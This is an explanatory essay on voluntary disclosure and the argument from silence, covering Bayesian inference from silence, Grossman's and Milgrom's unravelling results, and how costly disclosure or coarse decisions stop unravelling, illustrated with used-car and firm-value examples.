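# Silence as evidence of a flaw: when disclosure unravels and when it does not

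## What silence about a flaw can tell a listener

Economics and game theory use the term voluntary disclosure for situations in which people hold information that others want and are free to keep it to themselves. For example, a used-car owner has a mechanic's written inspection report, and a buyer knows it exists. The owner talks about the new tyres and the tidy interior but never shows the report. She has told no lies, but the buyer grows suspicious because an owner with a clean report would surely have shown it.

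Investors face the same puzzle when a company leaves a figure out of a presentation, and so do jurors when a defendant declines to testify. It also arises when one side in an argument lets a claim pass unchallenged, and in proposals to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge. Logic textbooks have long classed the buyer's kind of reasoning as a fallacy, the "argument from ignorance", which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some arguments of this kind are legitimate when treated as matters of probability, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

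### Bayes' rule applied to silence

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that governs how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 30% chance of a flaw amounts to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. For the silent owner the rule runs as follows, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

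P(flaw | silence) / P(no flaw | silence) = P(flaw) / P(no flaw) × P(silence | flaw) / P(silence | no flaw)

The first fraction after the equals sign is the buyer's odds of a flaw before the meeting. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often owners of flawed cars keep quiet divided by how often owners of sound cars do. Silence makes a flaw more probable if this ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, silence should not change the buyer's odds.

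Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use the ratio to judge whether an argument from silence is good or bad. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would have no evidence of it whether or not it was there, so the lack of evidence has no bearing on whether it exists. But when someone goes quiet after a partner asks about an affair, the silence is some evidence of one, because a person with any reluctance to lie will deny a false accusation more readily than a true one.

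To put invented numbers on the car example, suppose that 30% of used cars have a serious flaw, that owners of flawed cars withhold the report 90% of the time, and that owners of sound cars withhold it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 4.5 gives odds of about 1.93, or a 66% probability that a car with no report is flawed. Counting cars gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 cars, the owners of 270 of the 300 flawed cars and 140 of the 700 sound cars withhold the report, so 270 of the 410 cars without a report are flawed.

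How much this should worry the buyer depends on how common serious flaws are. If only 2% of cars had one, the same silence would raise the probability that the buyer's car has one to about 8%. Stephens (2011) stresses in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that an observation can count in favour of a hypothesis that remains very improbable.

If both groups of owners instead keep quiet 60% of the time, 180 flawed cars and 420 sound ones come with silence. The chance that a silent owner's car is flawed is then 180 out of 600, or 30%, which is what the buyer believed at the start. Something close to this can happen in real markets. A dealer who never hands out reports is equally silent about good and bad cars, so his silence about one car is no clue to its condition, though it may be a clue to the sort of stock he keeps. Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2015), in *Information Disclosure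 as a Matching Mechanism*, ran a field experiment in wholesale car auctions in which quality information was disclosed for randomly chosen cars, so a lack of disclosure was also no sign of a bad car.

If silence raises the chance of a flaw, offering to disclose must lower it, because a listener cannot coherently expect to grow more suspicious whatever the other side does. In the first set of numbers, 590 owners offer the report and only 30 of them have a flawed car, so the offer lowers the chance of a flaw to about 5% before the buyer reads the report. Weighted by how often each happens, the 66% after silence and the 5% after an offer average out to the original 30%.

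An essay on the website Read the Sequences describes a notorious breach of this rule. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the absence of any sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, since it suggested that saboteurs were biding their time. Under the formula, the absence of sabotage is evidence of a secret network only if it is more likely with a network than without one. But without a network it is almost certain, so a network could hardly make it more likely.

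### The owner's silence and the critic's silence

In a variation on the car sale, a rival dealer who wants to sell the buyer one of his own cars has also inspected the seller's car and raises no objection to it.

The owner and the rival are both silent about the same car, but their silences support opposite conclusions. The owner would gain by proving the car sound, so her silence is more likely if the car has a flaw. The rival would gain by pointing to a flaw, so his silence is more likely if there is none. The likelihood ratio for his silence is therefore below 1, and the buyer has slightly less reason to suspect a flaw. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, formally defend the first inference, arguing that under certain conditions the absence of an argument for a claim is itself a good argument against it. For the second, Stephens recalls the Sherlock Holmes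 story in which a dog does not bark at night. Holmes concludes that no stranger came by, since the dog would have barked at one.

A critic's silence suggests that there is no flaw only if someone has looked for one. If no one has searched for a drug's harmful side effects, Stephens points out, the lack of known side effects is not even slight evidence that the drug is harmless. Even a search may not be enough if something hides the flaw from the person who would report it. In Stephens's example of a cabin in the snow, an absence of bear tracks normally suggests an absence of bears, but not if a friend who likes to cover up tracks is staying there too. Similarly, a rival dealer's silence about a car is of little use to the buyer if the dealer never lifted the bonnet or has a private reason to stay on good terms with the owner.

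Young and colleagues built these considerations into a model of how a listener should reason. The listener asks what the silent person would like people to believe, how much that person knows, and how strongly the setting discourages lying. Silence suggests that the person wanted to say something but did not believe it and was unwilling to lie. The person may also be silent out of ignorance, so silence should carry less weight when the person probably knows nothing.

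To see whether people reason this way, the researchers gave 325 British participants eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. The question invited him to confirm either a success or a failure. He was either the finance minister or a junior member of the governing party with no role in finance. The question came either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. Participants inferred that whatever the politician would have liked to say was probably false, and the inference was stronger when he was the minister and when he was in Parliament. Using starting beliefs from a separate group of 49 people, the model accounted for 98% of the variation among the average answers, which is a close fit, but there were only eight averages to fit.

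The results of their other study fit the model less well. In it, a man named Keith said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed a workplace offence. When Keith was Carl's friend, participants took his silence as a sign of Carl's guilt, as the model predicts. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicts that his silence would help Carl most if the two worked together every day and the question came at an official enquiry. Instead, participants' judgments shifted more when Keith rarely saw Carl at work, and when the question came at a party. The study also lost nearly half its planned observations to a programming error, so its results should not be given much weight. Young and colleagues plausibly suggest that even an enemy may hesitate to inform on a colleague. If a critic has other reasons to keep quiet, his silence is poor evidence that there is no flaw.

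### Proof, cheap talk and costly signals

The rates of silence in the examples so far were assumed. In life they result from people's choices, which depend on what those people expect others to conclude. Game theory is used to study such choices. In its terms, the speaker is the party who holds the information and decides what to disclose, and the listener is the party who forms a belief and acts on it. (Many papers call them the sender and the receiver.) What the speaker privately knows is the speaker's type. In the car sale, the owner is the speaker, the buyer is the listener, and the type is the condition of the car.

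What silence tells a listener depends heavily on what the speaker can offer besides words. Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) distinguish mere words from other signals by which messages each type of speaker can send and whether sending a message directly affects anyone's payoff.

A claim is cheap talk when anyone can make it freely, whether or not it is true. A car seller's "She runs beautifully" is an example, since the owner of a wreck can say it just as easily. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains why such a claim cannot help a buyer. All owners want the highest price, so if some phrase fetched a higher price, all of them would use it, and it would no longer distinguish one car from another. Cheap talk can carry information when the two sides partly agree on what should happen. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker then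 in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. A seller who simply wants more money has no such common ground with the buyer.

The damage can spread well beyond one sale. Lewis (2009), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, a study of the car auctions on eBay Motors, works through a small example with three equally common kinds of car:

| Car | Worth to buyers | Worth to its owner |
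|---|---|---|
| Peach | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Apple | $1,800 | $1,500 |
| Lemon | $1,100 | $1,000 |

If buyers cannot tell the cars apart, they will pay the average value, $1,800. The peach's owner would rather keep her car at that price, so peaches leave the market. Buyers will then pay only $1,450, the average for apples and lemons, which is too little for the apple's owner, so only lemons sell. If owners can prove at no cost which kind of car they have, all three kinds sell for what they are worth to buyers.

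Verifiable evidence, which some writers call hard evidence, is a disclosure that the speaker can withhold but cannot fake. The mechanic's report qualifies if the buyer can call the garage to check it. Evidence may be verifiable in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist with a piano in the room can play her best to prove that she is at least that good, because nobody can play above their ability, but she cannot prove that she is no better, since she might be holding back.

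Usually some institution makes disclosures reliable. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, mentions auditors and the threat of a lawsuit. Lewis found that on eBay Motors the listing page in effect set the terms of the contract. eBay kept the page for at least 20 days after the sale, a material misstatement on it was fraud, and most buyers collected the car in person and could compare it with the photographs. History reports serve a similar purpose at dealerships. *Can You Judge a Car by Its History?*, a study of dealers who changed their policy on giving such reports away, found that cars with a free report sold five and a half days sooner, a 14% reduction in time to sale.

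Verifiable evidence can be incomplete, because a speaker can choose which true facts to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's lifetime costs. Every figure in the chart may be accurate, but the buyer still has to wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

A costly signal proves nothing directly, and any type could send it, but it costs the worse types more. A warranty is the usual example. Suppose buyers will pay $4,000 extra for a car with a warranty, and the expected cost of repairs under it is $300 for the owner of a sound car and $4,800 for the owner of a flawed one. Offering the warranty would gain the first owner $3,700 and lose the second $800, so only sound cars carry one. A buyer can therefore infer that a car with a warranty is sound without inspecting it. The drawback, as Sobel notes of costly signals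 in general, is that good types often have to spend money to set themselves apart.

The speaker's choices and the listener's beliefs are in equilibrium when neither party could gain by acting differently and the listener's beliefs follow from the speaker's actual behaviour by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies. If no type of speaker ever stays silent, silence has probability zero and the rule does not apply to it, so the theorist must add an assumption about what the listener would conclude from silence.

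The earlier figures fail this test. Suppose that buyers value a sound car at $10,000 and a flawed one at $6,000, that they pay what they expect a car to be worth, and that every owner has a report and can show it for free. With a 66% chance of a flaw, a car whose owner keeps quiet sells for about $7,370. The 20% of owners of sound cars who keep quiet therefore lose more than $2,600 each. The 10% of owners of flawed cars who show their reports get $6,000, when they could have had $7,370 by keeping quiet. Both groups have reason to change what they do, and once they do, buyers have to change what they infer from silence.

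That pressure comes entirely from the buyer's suspicion, since no law obliges the owner to show anything. Yet plenty of people who could disclose do not. Bond and Zeng observe in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that companies withhold information that bears on their value, defendants stay silent, and politicians keep old tax returns private, even though their audiences often react badly. Can the listener's suspicion alone bring out the truth?

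## The argument that everyone discloses in the end

In theory, silence can be evidence of a flaw. Suppose a mechanic has graded every used car from 1 to 5, and the five grades are equally common. Each grade adds $1,000 to a car's value to buyers, so a grade 1 car is worth $1,000 and a grade 5 car is worth $5,000. Every owner has a report and can show it for free. Buyers know this, and they pay what they expect a car to be worth.

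If no owner showed her report, buyers would pay the average value, $3,000, for any car. Owners of grade 4 and grade 5 cars would therefore show their reports to get $4,000 and $5,000. Only cars of grades 1, 2 and 3 would then be sold without a report, and buyers who realised this would pay only $2,000 for one. At that price, the owner of a grade 3 car does better to show her report. Once she does, a car without a report is worth $1,500 on average, so the owner of a grade 2 car does better to show hers too. That leaves only grade 1, and a car without a report now sells for $1,000. Its owner gets $1,000 whether she shows the report or not.

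Economists call this chain of reasoning unravelling. It starts from the same pressure that drove the peaches out of Lewis's example market. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, examined certification as an alternative to leaving the market. Using labour market examples, he described a process that "unravels from the top down", with the best sellers certifying first.

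American makers of electrical devices have had such an option since 1894, when fire insurers set up a bureau that tested devices for a fee. Dranove and Jin (2010) note in their research survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, that the tests let makers of good devices set themselves apart from inferior competitors.

### A proof that needs no rounds

Describing disclosure in successive rounds makes the result easy to see, but it is a clumsy way to prove it. *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides by Jiang, uses the example of a manager selling a firm whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The market first prices a silent firm at 1/2, so managers of firms worth more than that disclose. The price of a silent firm then drops to 1/4, then to 1/8, and so on. By the tenth round it is about 0.001, but after any finite number of rounds some managers are still silent.

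The proof covers all the rounds at once. The listener cannot tell apart any speakers who stay silent in equilibrium, so they all get the same price, which is the average value of the group. If their values differed, some would be worth more than the average and would get more by disclosing, so their silence would not be an equilibrium.

So only speakers with the same value can stay silent together, and that value must be the lowest. If only the owners of grade 3 cars kept quiet, for example, a car without a report would sell for $3,000, and the owners of grade 1 and grade 2 cars would withhold their reports too.

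Jiang writes the proof in terms of a threshold, the type at which a speaker is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Everyone above the threshold v* discloses, so the price of silence is the average of the values below it:

v* = E[v | v ≤ v*]

The left side is what a speaker at the threshold gets by disclosing, and the right side is what she gets by keeping quiet. If all values are equally likely, the average of the values between 0 and v* is v*/2, so the two sides are equal only when v* is 0. With other distributions, the average is still below v* unless the range has shrunk to a single point.

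The proof also applies to the earlier example, in which sound cars were worth $10,000 and flawed ones $6,000. In equilibrium, every owner of a sound car shows her report. A buyer can therefore be certain that a silent owner's car is flawed, however rare flaws are, and the car sells for $6,000.

Buyers can work out what silence means without watching the price of a silent seller's car fall in stages from $3,000 to $2,000 to $1,500, and in equilibrium they never pay those prices. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, stresses that his buyers have no past experience with the seller. They ask which seller would profit from saying nothing.

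Equilibrium analysis assumes that buyers have the right beliefs about silent sellers, but doesn't explain how they formed them. A buyer who has to work out those beliefs herself must think about what sellers expect buyers to conclude, and then about how sellers will respond to that conclusion. If she stops after the first round of this reasoning, she will offer $2,000 for a car that is worth $1,000.

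### Milgrom's persuasion game

So far, the owners could only show the whole report or show nothing. Real sellers can also show some of the figures or describe them vaguely. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, allowed for this in a model of a sales encounter. The model is an example of what he named persuasion games, in which interested parties try to influence a decision by choosing what to report.

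In the model, a salesman has N pieces of data about his product, such as test results. The buyer does not know the product's quality and decides how many units to buy at a given price. Each further unit is worth less to her than the one before, so the better she expects the product to be, the more units she buys. The salesman's commission rises with the number of units she buys, so he always wants her to expect higher quality.

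The salesman can be as vague as he likes, but he cannot lie. Formally, a report is a set of possible data that must include the true data. Suppose he is selling a furnace with an efficiency of 90%. He may give that figure, claim only that the efficiency is at least 80%, or say nothing, which is the same as reporting that it could be anything. But he may not claim that it is at least 95%. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could enforce this rule.

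After hearing a report, the buyer knows that the truth lies somewhere in the set, but she may draw a narrower conclusion. If the salesman claims that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard, she might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. Milgrom's equilibrium has three conditions:

- The buyer purchases the amount that is best for her, given her conclusion.
- The salesman chooses whichever true report sells the most units.
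- The buyer's conclusion from a report fits the data that would actually lead the salesman to make it.

Milgrom proves, also without using rounds, that in every such equilibrium the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Whatever his data are, the salesman can report them exactly, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the exact data would. Under Bayes' rule, the buyer's estimates must average out to her estimate before the salesman spoke, and so must the estimates she would form from exact data. Since her actual estimates are never lower than the exact ones and have the same average, the two must be equal.

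Owners of the five grades of car can get at least $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 respectively by showing their reports. These amounts average $3,000, which is the most buyers will pay on average, so buyers cannot overpay for one car without underpaying for another.

The salesman discloses fully because of the buyer's strategy, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". She takes every report to mean the worst that it could truthfully mean. If the salesman claims an efficiency of at least 80%, she assumes 80%. Since a vague report has to include the truth, its worst case can never be better than the truth, and the salesman gains nothing by being vague. If the true efficiency is 90%, the best he can do is claim either 90% or "at least 90%". Milgrom counts both as full disclosure, because the buyer ends up with the same estimate. Buyers apply the same scepticism when they treat a car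 without a report as grade 1.

With a looser definition of equilibrium, the game has other solutions. In one, the buyer ignores the salesman and always buys the same amount, so he has no reason to tell her anything useful, and neither could gain by changing course alone. Milgrom finds this unreasonable, since the buyer would have to ignore even a precise report she could see was relevant. He therefore uses the sequential equilibrium of the game theorists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, which requires the buyer to act in her own interest after any report, including those the salesman never makes in equilibrium.

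In the model, the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", so she can tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that this assumption is extreme. He suggests that a more realistic model would leave the buyer unsure how many pieces of data the salesman has, but he does not develop such a model.

He does work out what happens when the buyer has time for only some of the data. In this version each piece of data is separate evidence of quality, and a higher score is better news. The salesman shows his best scores, as many as the buyer can take in, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed. If he has ten test scores and shows her a 9 and an 8, she concludes that the other eight are 8 or lower. She is as sceptical as before, but she does not find out whether the hidden scores are mostly 7s or mostly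 2s.

### Grossman's apples and warranties

Grossman reached the same result by essentially the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledged. In Grossman's example, a seller of boxed apples is not allowed to lie about how many apples a box contains. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, she can conclude that the box is empty.

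Grossman was mainly interested in sellers without competitors. When many firms compete, the good ones fairly obviously want to stand out. But a new product often comes from a single firm, and buyers tend to know little about it. To give the seller the strongest reason to stay silent, Grossman also assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again. Even so, the seller discloses everything in Grossman's model. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, this result was surprising at the time because George Akerlof's 1970 work on lemons had shown how sellers' private knowledge could damage a market.

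Grossman presented his theorem as a generalisation of a result in Hart and Grossman (1980), *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*. That paper covers tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy up a company's shares, and laws that require the bidder to state his purpose.

He also extended the argument to cases in which a seller cannot prove quality. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer if it keeps running and $6,000 if it breaks down. Nobody can verify how well the manufacturer built it, but everyone can see whether it breaks down. With a full warranty, the seller pays the buyer $4,000 after a breakdown. The buyer gets $10,000 in total value either way, so she will pay $10,000 whatever the odds of a breakdown.

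Now suppose the seller offers only $2,000 of cover and charges $9,500. Compared with the full warranty, he gives up $500 in price and saves $2,000 each time a car breaks down, so he gains only if the chance of a breakdown is above 25%. But the buyer's expected uncovered loss is then more than the $500 discount. Since the offer benefits the seller only when it is bad for the buyer, a buyer who understands this will turn it down, treating missing cover just as she would a missing report.

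Good and bad sellers therefore both end up offering the full warranty. It protects the buyer so completely that she no longer needs to know whether the car is sound. Because every seller offers it, the warranty does not reveal which cars are sound, as it would if only owners of sound cars could afford to give one. The argument assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown. Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common, and observed that people can buy health insurance, but usually not from their doctor.

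He also concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying makes a law requiring disclosure unnecessary. He thought such a requirement could even do harm, since sellers who feared lawsuits might overwhelm buyers with irrelevant facts. He saw the appeal of a disclosure law for products such as houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer does not know what to ask about. But he urged readers to treat his conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

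### Six premises

Dranove and Jin report that unravelling often does not occur in practice. Since the proof is valid, at least one of its six premises must be false in those markets. Each premise supports a particular step of the proof.

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The speaker knows the truth, and the listener knows that she knows it. | In working out who is silent: the group contains only people who chose silence, and no good types who had nothing to show. |
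| The speaker can prove the truth and cannot fake it. | In letting above-average types leave the silent group: they get their full value, and worse types cannot copy them. |
| Disclosure costs the speaker nothing. | In comparing the two prices: a speaker gains by disclosing even if she is only slightly above the average. |
| The speaker always wants the listener to think better of her. | In giving above-average types a motive to leave the silent group. |
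| The listener responds to every improvement in her own belief. | In rewarding those who leave: a higher estimate always brings a higher price. |
| The listener reads silence sceptically. | In setting the price of silence: it falls as the better types leave, until it reaches the lowest value. |

Jiang lists only two of these as assumptions: that the manager is known to be informed and that disclosure is free. The others are easy to miss because they are part of the set-up. A manager who wants the highest price wants the market to think well of the firm, and a market that pays the expected value changes the price whenever its estimate changes.

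Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, gives an example in which the types are again the numbers 1 to 5, but the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be as close to 3 as possible rather than as high as possible. A job applicant might want this if she is afraid of seeming either underqualified or overqualified. If the types are equally likely, 1 and 5 can both report "I am either a 1 or a 5". The listener's best estimate is then 3, which is exactly what both want. Types 2 and 4 can do the same. Type 5 has no wish to prove that she is well above her group's average, because that would move the estimate away from 3.

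The premise about the listener's response fails whenever she makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose expected grade is at least 2. If no applicant discloses, the expected grade is 3 and the employer hires them all. A grade 5 applicant could prove that she is better than the rest, but she has no reason to, since she would be hired either way.

Speakers may also stay silent if uncertainty leads the listener to choose a higher action. In another of Wu's examples, the listener chooses a number between −2 and 1, and the speaker wants it to be high. The listener would choose 0.5 if she knew that one state was true and −2 if she knew that the other was, but she would choose 1 if she thought the two were equally likely. Speakers in both states therefore prefer to leave her unsure. Wu rules this out by assuming that each further increase in the listener's action is worth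 less to her than the one before. A listener who is unsure between two states then chooses something between the actions she would take if she knew which was true.

With that assumption, a speaker who can prove any true statement and always wants the listener to take a higher action discloses everything useful in every equilibrium. If the speaker's or the listener's preferences differ from those assumed here, full disclosure can still be an equilibrium, but there may be others in which the speaker hides something.

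The sceptical reading follows partly from the other premises. If some owners are silent, Bayes' rule and the owners' incentives together imply that their cars are grade 1. If every owner shows her report, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what buyers would believe about a silent owner, but the equilibrium still depends on what they would pay for her car. If they would pay $1,500, the owner of a grade 1 car would withhold her report. She shows it only if buyers would take a silent owner's car to be grade 1.

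For real buyers, though, scepticism has to be a separate premise, because they may not think the matter through. Suppose buyers always pay $3,000 for a car without a report. The owners of grade 4 and grade 5 cars will disclose, but the unravelling stops there. The other owners can stay silent, and buyers will overpay for those owners' cars by $1,000 on average, unless someone else who knows the truth, such as a rival dealer, speaks up.

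## When disclosure costs something or may not help the speaker

Disclosure usually costs something. A car owner may have to pay a mechanic before she can prove anything, and a company that publishes its profit on each product also informs its competitors. If an owner's car is only slightly better than the average car among owners who stay silent, she would gain too little from proof to pay for it, so the unravelling stops before it reaches the worst cars.

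### What a fee does to silence

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the listener pays the quality she expects, and proof costs the speaker an amount c. A speaker of quality v gets v − c by disclosing. If everyone below a threshold v* keeps quiet, each of them gets the average quality of that group, v*/2. A speaker at the threshold does equally well either way:

v* − c = v*/2, so v* = 2c

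With a cost of 0.1, speakers below 0.2 stay silent, and the listener values a silent speaker's product at 0.1. That is still far below the 0.5 she expected before the speaker had a chance to disclose. But she can no longer infer that a silent speaker is the worst type, and one of quality 0.19 gets only about half of what the product is worth. As the cost rises, silence lowers the listener's estimate less. At a cost of 0.3, speakers below 0.6 stay silent, and she values their products at 0.3. At 0.5 or more, even the best speaker gains nothing by disclosing, so the listener learns nothing from silence.

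The effect of the fee depends on its size relative to the range of quality. If quality ran from 0 to 10 and proof still cost 0.1, the threshold would still be 0.2, but only 2% of speakers would fall below it.

Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia published early models of costly disclosure in 1982 and 1983. In his 2001 survey, *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia stresses that managers in such models withhold bad news even though investors presume that withheld news is worse. The managers accept the lower share price because disclosure would cost more. He finds the loss from revealing commercially sensitive information the most compelling example of such a cost. Because this loss can shrink with time, it may also explain why managers delay news that has to come out eventually.

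Verrecchia also questions these models, because shareholders might prefer a contract that forbids managers to disclose voluntarily if disclosure costs the company money and raises its share price only briefly. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, Jovanovic (1982) similarly concluded that the market produces more disclosure than is good for society, and that the government should subsidise sales made without disclosure.

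In the example with a cost of 0.1, buyers pay 0.5 on average whether or not anyone discloses. If nobody discloses, sellers keep all of it. In equilibrium, 80% of sellers pay 0.1 for proof, which leaves sellers with 0.42 on average. The spending only moves money from worse sellers to better ones. Sellers as a group would gain from an agreement not to disclose, but those with the best products would break it.

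Jovanovic cautioned that his results seem to depend on special features of his model, in particular the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality. They also depend on how buyers respond to expected quality. Celik's *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient* (2014) considers a buyer who buys more units when she expects higher quality. Sellers still never disclose too little if every quality is worth buying and all are equally likely. They may disclose too little if some qualities are not worth buying, or if the buyer thinks the lowest quality is especially likely. Silence can then lower her estimate so far that she buys little or none of a product she would have wanted.

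Even a tiny fee can prevent full disclosure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) studies people who can pay to certify how recently they observed something that keeps changing, such as a borrower's creditworthiness. An observation becomes less useful with age, but each additional day reduces its usefulness by less than the day before. If there is no limit on how old an observation can be, the loss from an additional day eventually falls below any fee, so people with fresh information certify it and those with stale information stay silent.

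### When the listener does not know the cost

A buyer often cannot tell what disclosure would cost a particular seller. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model a manager who privately knows both her firm's value and her cost of disclosing it. With the lowest possible value set at zero, they prove that full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the firm's value is at least as large as the cost with probability one. If investors value a silent firm at zero, a manager will disclose whenever her firm's value covers the cost.

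A fixed cost of 0.1 fails this test because a firm worth 0.05 would lose 0.05 by disclosing, but a cost equal to a tenth of the firm's value passes. If values are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, every manager discloses with the proportional cost, even though all but the worst pay to do so, which shows that a positive cost is not enough to stop unravelling.

But passing the test doesn't guarantee full disclosure. Suppose disclosure costs 60% of a firm's value. In one equilibrium, investors take silence as the worst possible news and value a silent firm at zero, so every manager discloses and keeps 40% of the value. In another, no manager discloses, so investors learn nothing from silence and value a silent firm at 0.5. Even the manager of the best firm then stays silent, because disclosing would yield only 0.4.

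Bertomeu and colleagues choose between such equilibria by asking whether managers could credibly propose a more favourable interpretation of silence. A proposal is credible if it would be accurate once every manager who gained from it adopted it. In the 60% example, all managers would gain if investors treated silent firms as average, and silent firms would be average if all managers kept quiet. This test always selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure. It assumes that investors would accept the managers' proposal, but a habitually suspicious investor might not.

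Uncertainty about costs also makes silence harder to interpret. Return to qualities from 0 to 1, but suppose half of the sellers can disclose for free and the other half must pay 0.2. The average cost is still 0.1. In equilibrium, the first group stays silent below about 0.14 and the second below about 0.34. Silence is now worth 0.14 instead of 0.1, because some fairly good sellers are silent only because proof is expensive for them. The share of silent sellers rises from 20% to 24%. (A seller who has no report at all is an extreme case, since no affordable payment would let her show one.)

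Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated disclosure costs that were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, and they say models with a single known cost would rule this out. But such models allow it if bad news means quality below what buyers expected beforehand. With a fixed cost of 0.1, a seller of quality 0.3 discloses even though buyers expected 0.5.

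### When the listener makes a coarse decision

Even if disclosure is free, unravelling can stop when the listener makes a yes-or-no decision, as the employer does in the earlier hiring example. Suppose the price is fixed and a buyer purchases one unit whenever she expects quality to be at least 0.4. If nobody discloses, she expects 0.5 and buys. There is therefore an equilibrium in which every type stays silent and sells, so silence is no evidence of a flaw. This includes the 40% whose products she would refuse if she knew their quality.

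In another equilibrium of the same market, the buyer takes silence to mean a quality of zero. Sellers at or above 0.4 must prove their quality to sell. Those below 0.4 cannot sell whatever they do, and if they stay silent, the average quality of silent sellers is 0.2. The buyer's expectations alone determine which equilibrium occurs.

When a buyer is harder to please, sellers can do better with a vague claim than with silence. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) describe a seller who offers a product alone or bundled with an add-on. The buyer takes the bundle if she expects quality to be at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise nothing. Suppose first that the seller earns money only from the bundle. If every seller above 1/2 claims "at least 1/2", the buyer correctly expects an average quality of 3/4 and takes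 the bundle. Half of all sellers then sell the bundle, compared with a quarter under full disclosure. A buyer in Milgrom's model would take the same claim to mean exactly 1/2.

If the product alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle, the best equilibrium for sellers groups them in a stranger way:

| Quality | What the buyer takes |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Nothing |
| 1/4 to 5/16 | The bundle |
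| 5/16 to 11/16 | The product alone |
| Above 11/16 | The bundle |

Some mediocre sellers send the same message as the best ones, which Milgrom's rule for truthful reports allows. Together they average 3/4 in quality, just enough for the buyer to take the bundle. Sellers in the middle group average 1/2. None of them can get a better deal by proving her exact quality, since even the best of them, at 11/16, falls short of the 3/4 needed for the bundle. If a bundle earns 1, sellers earn about 0.56 on average, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure.

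Shishkin and colleagues prove that this nested pattern is general. When the listener chooses among finitely many actions and bases her choice on expected quality, groups of this kind, in which one may surround others, can produce any average payoff that the speaker can get in equilibrium. In the speaker's best equilibrium, the listener is only just willing to do what the speaker wants. The same market can have equilibria that give the speaker any average payoff from that of full disclosure up to the best one.

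The temptation to disclose still limits what speakers can hide. If the product alone earned 0.6, sellers would prefer to commit in advance to a plan that put some qualities above 3/4 in the middle group. Without that commitment, sellers with those qualities would prove them and sell the bundle instead.

### When the listener can take the whole gain

Buyers may also prefer to keep some information to themselves. Suppose a buyer knows what a painting is worth to her, and the seller will name a single price that she can accept or refuse. If she proves that it is worth 0.8 to her, he will charge 0.8 and she will gain nothing. If buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and nobody discloses, his most profitable price is 0.5, so she gains 0.3.

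*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows why the unravelling argument fails when a buyer can disclose her value to a seller. In Milgrom's model, any group of different types contains someone who would gain by leaving it and proving her type. But a buyer never gains by proving her exact value, because the seller would then take the whole gain from the sale.

Partial disclosure can still help both sides. Suppose buyers with values below 0.5 prove only that fact. The seller then charges them 0.25, and those with values between 0.25 and 0.5 can buy for less than the product is worth to them. Buyers with higher values stay silent and pay 0.5, the same price as if nobody could disclose. The seller can infer from their silence that their values are at least 0.5, but they still pay less than they would if the seller knew their exact values.

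Ali and colleagues compare voluntary disclosure with information design, in which the speaker, before knowing her own type, commits to a rule for what the listener will learn. They prove that an equilibrium of the disclosure game can match, at least approximately, any pair of average payoffs that such a rule can produce. The theorem requires that the speaker never strictly gains by fully revealing her type, and that every message has a "worst-case type" that no speaker able to send the message would want to be taken for. It also requires technical assumptions about continuity.

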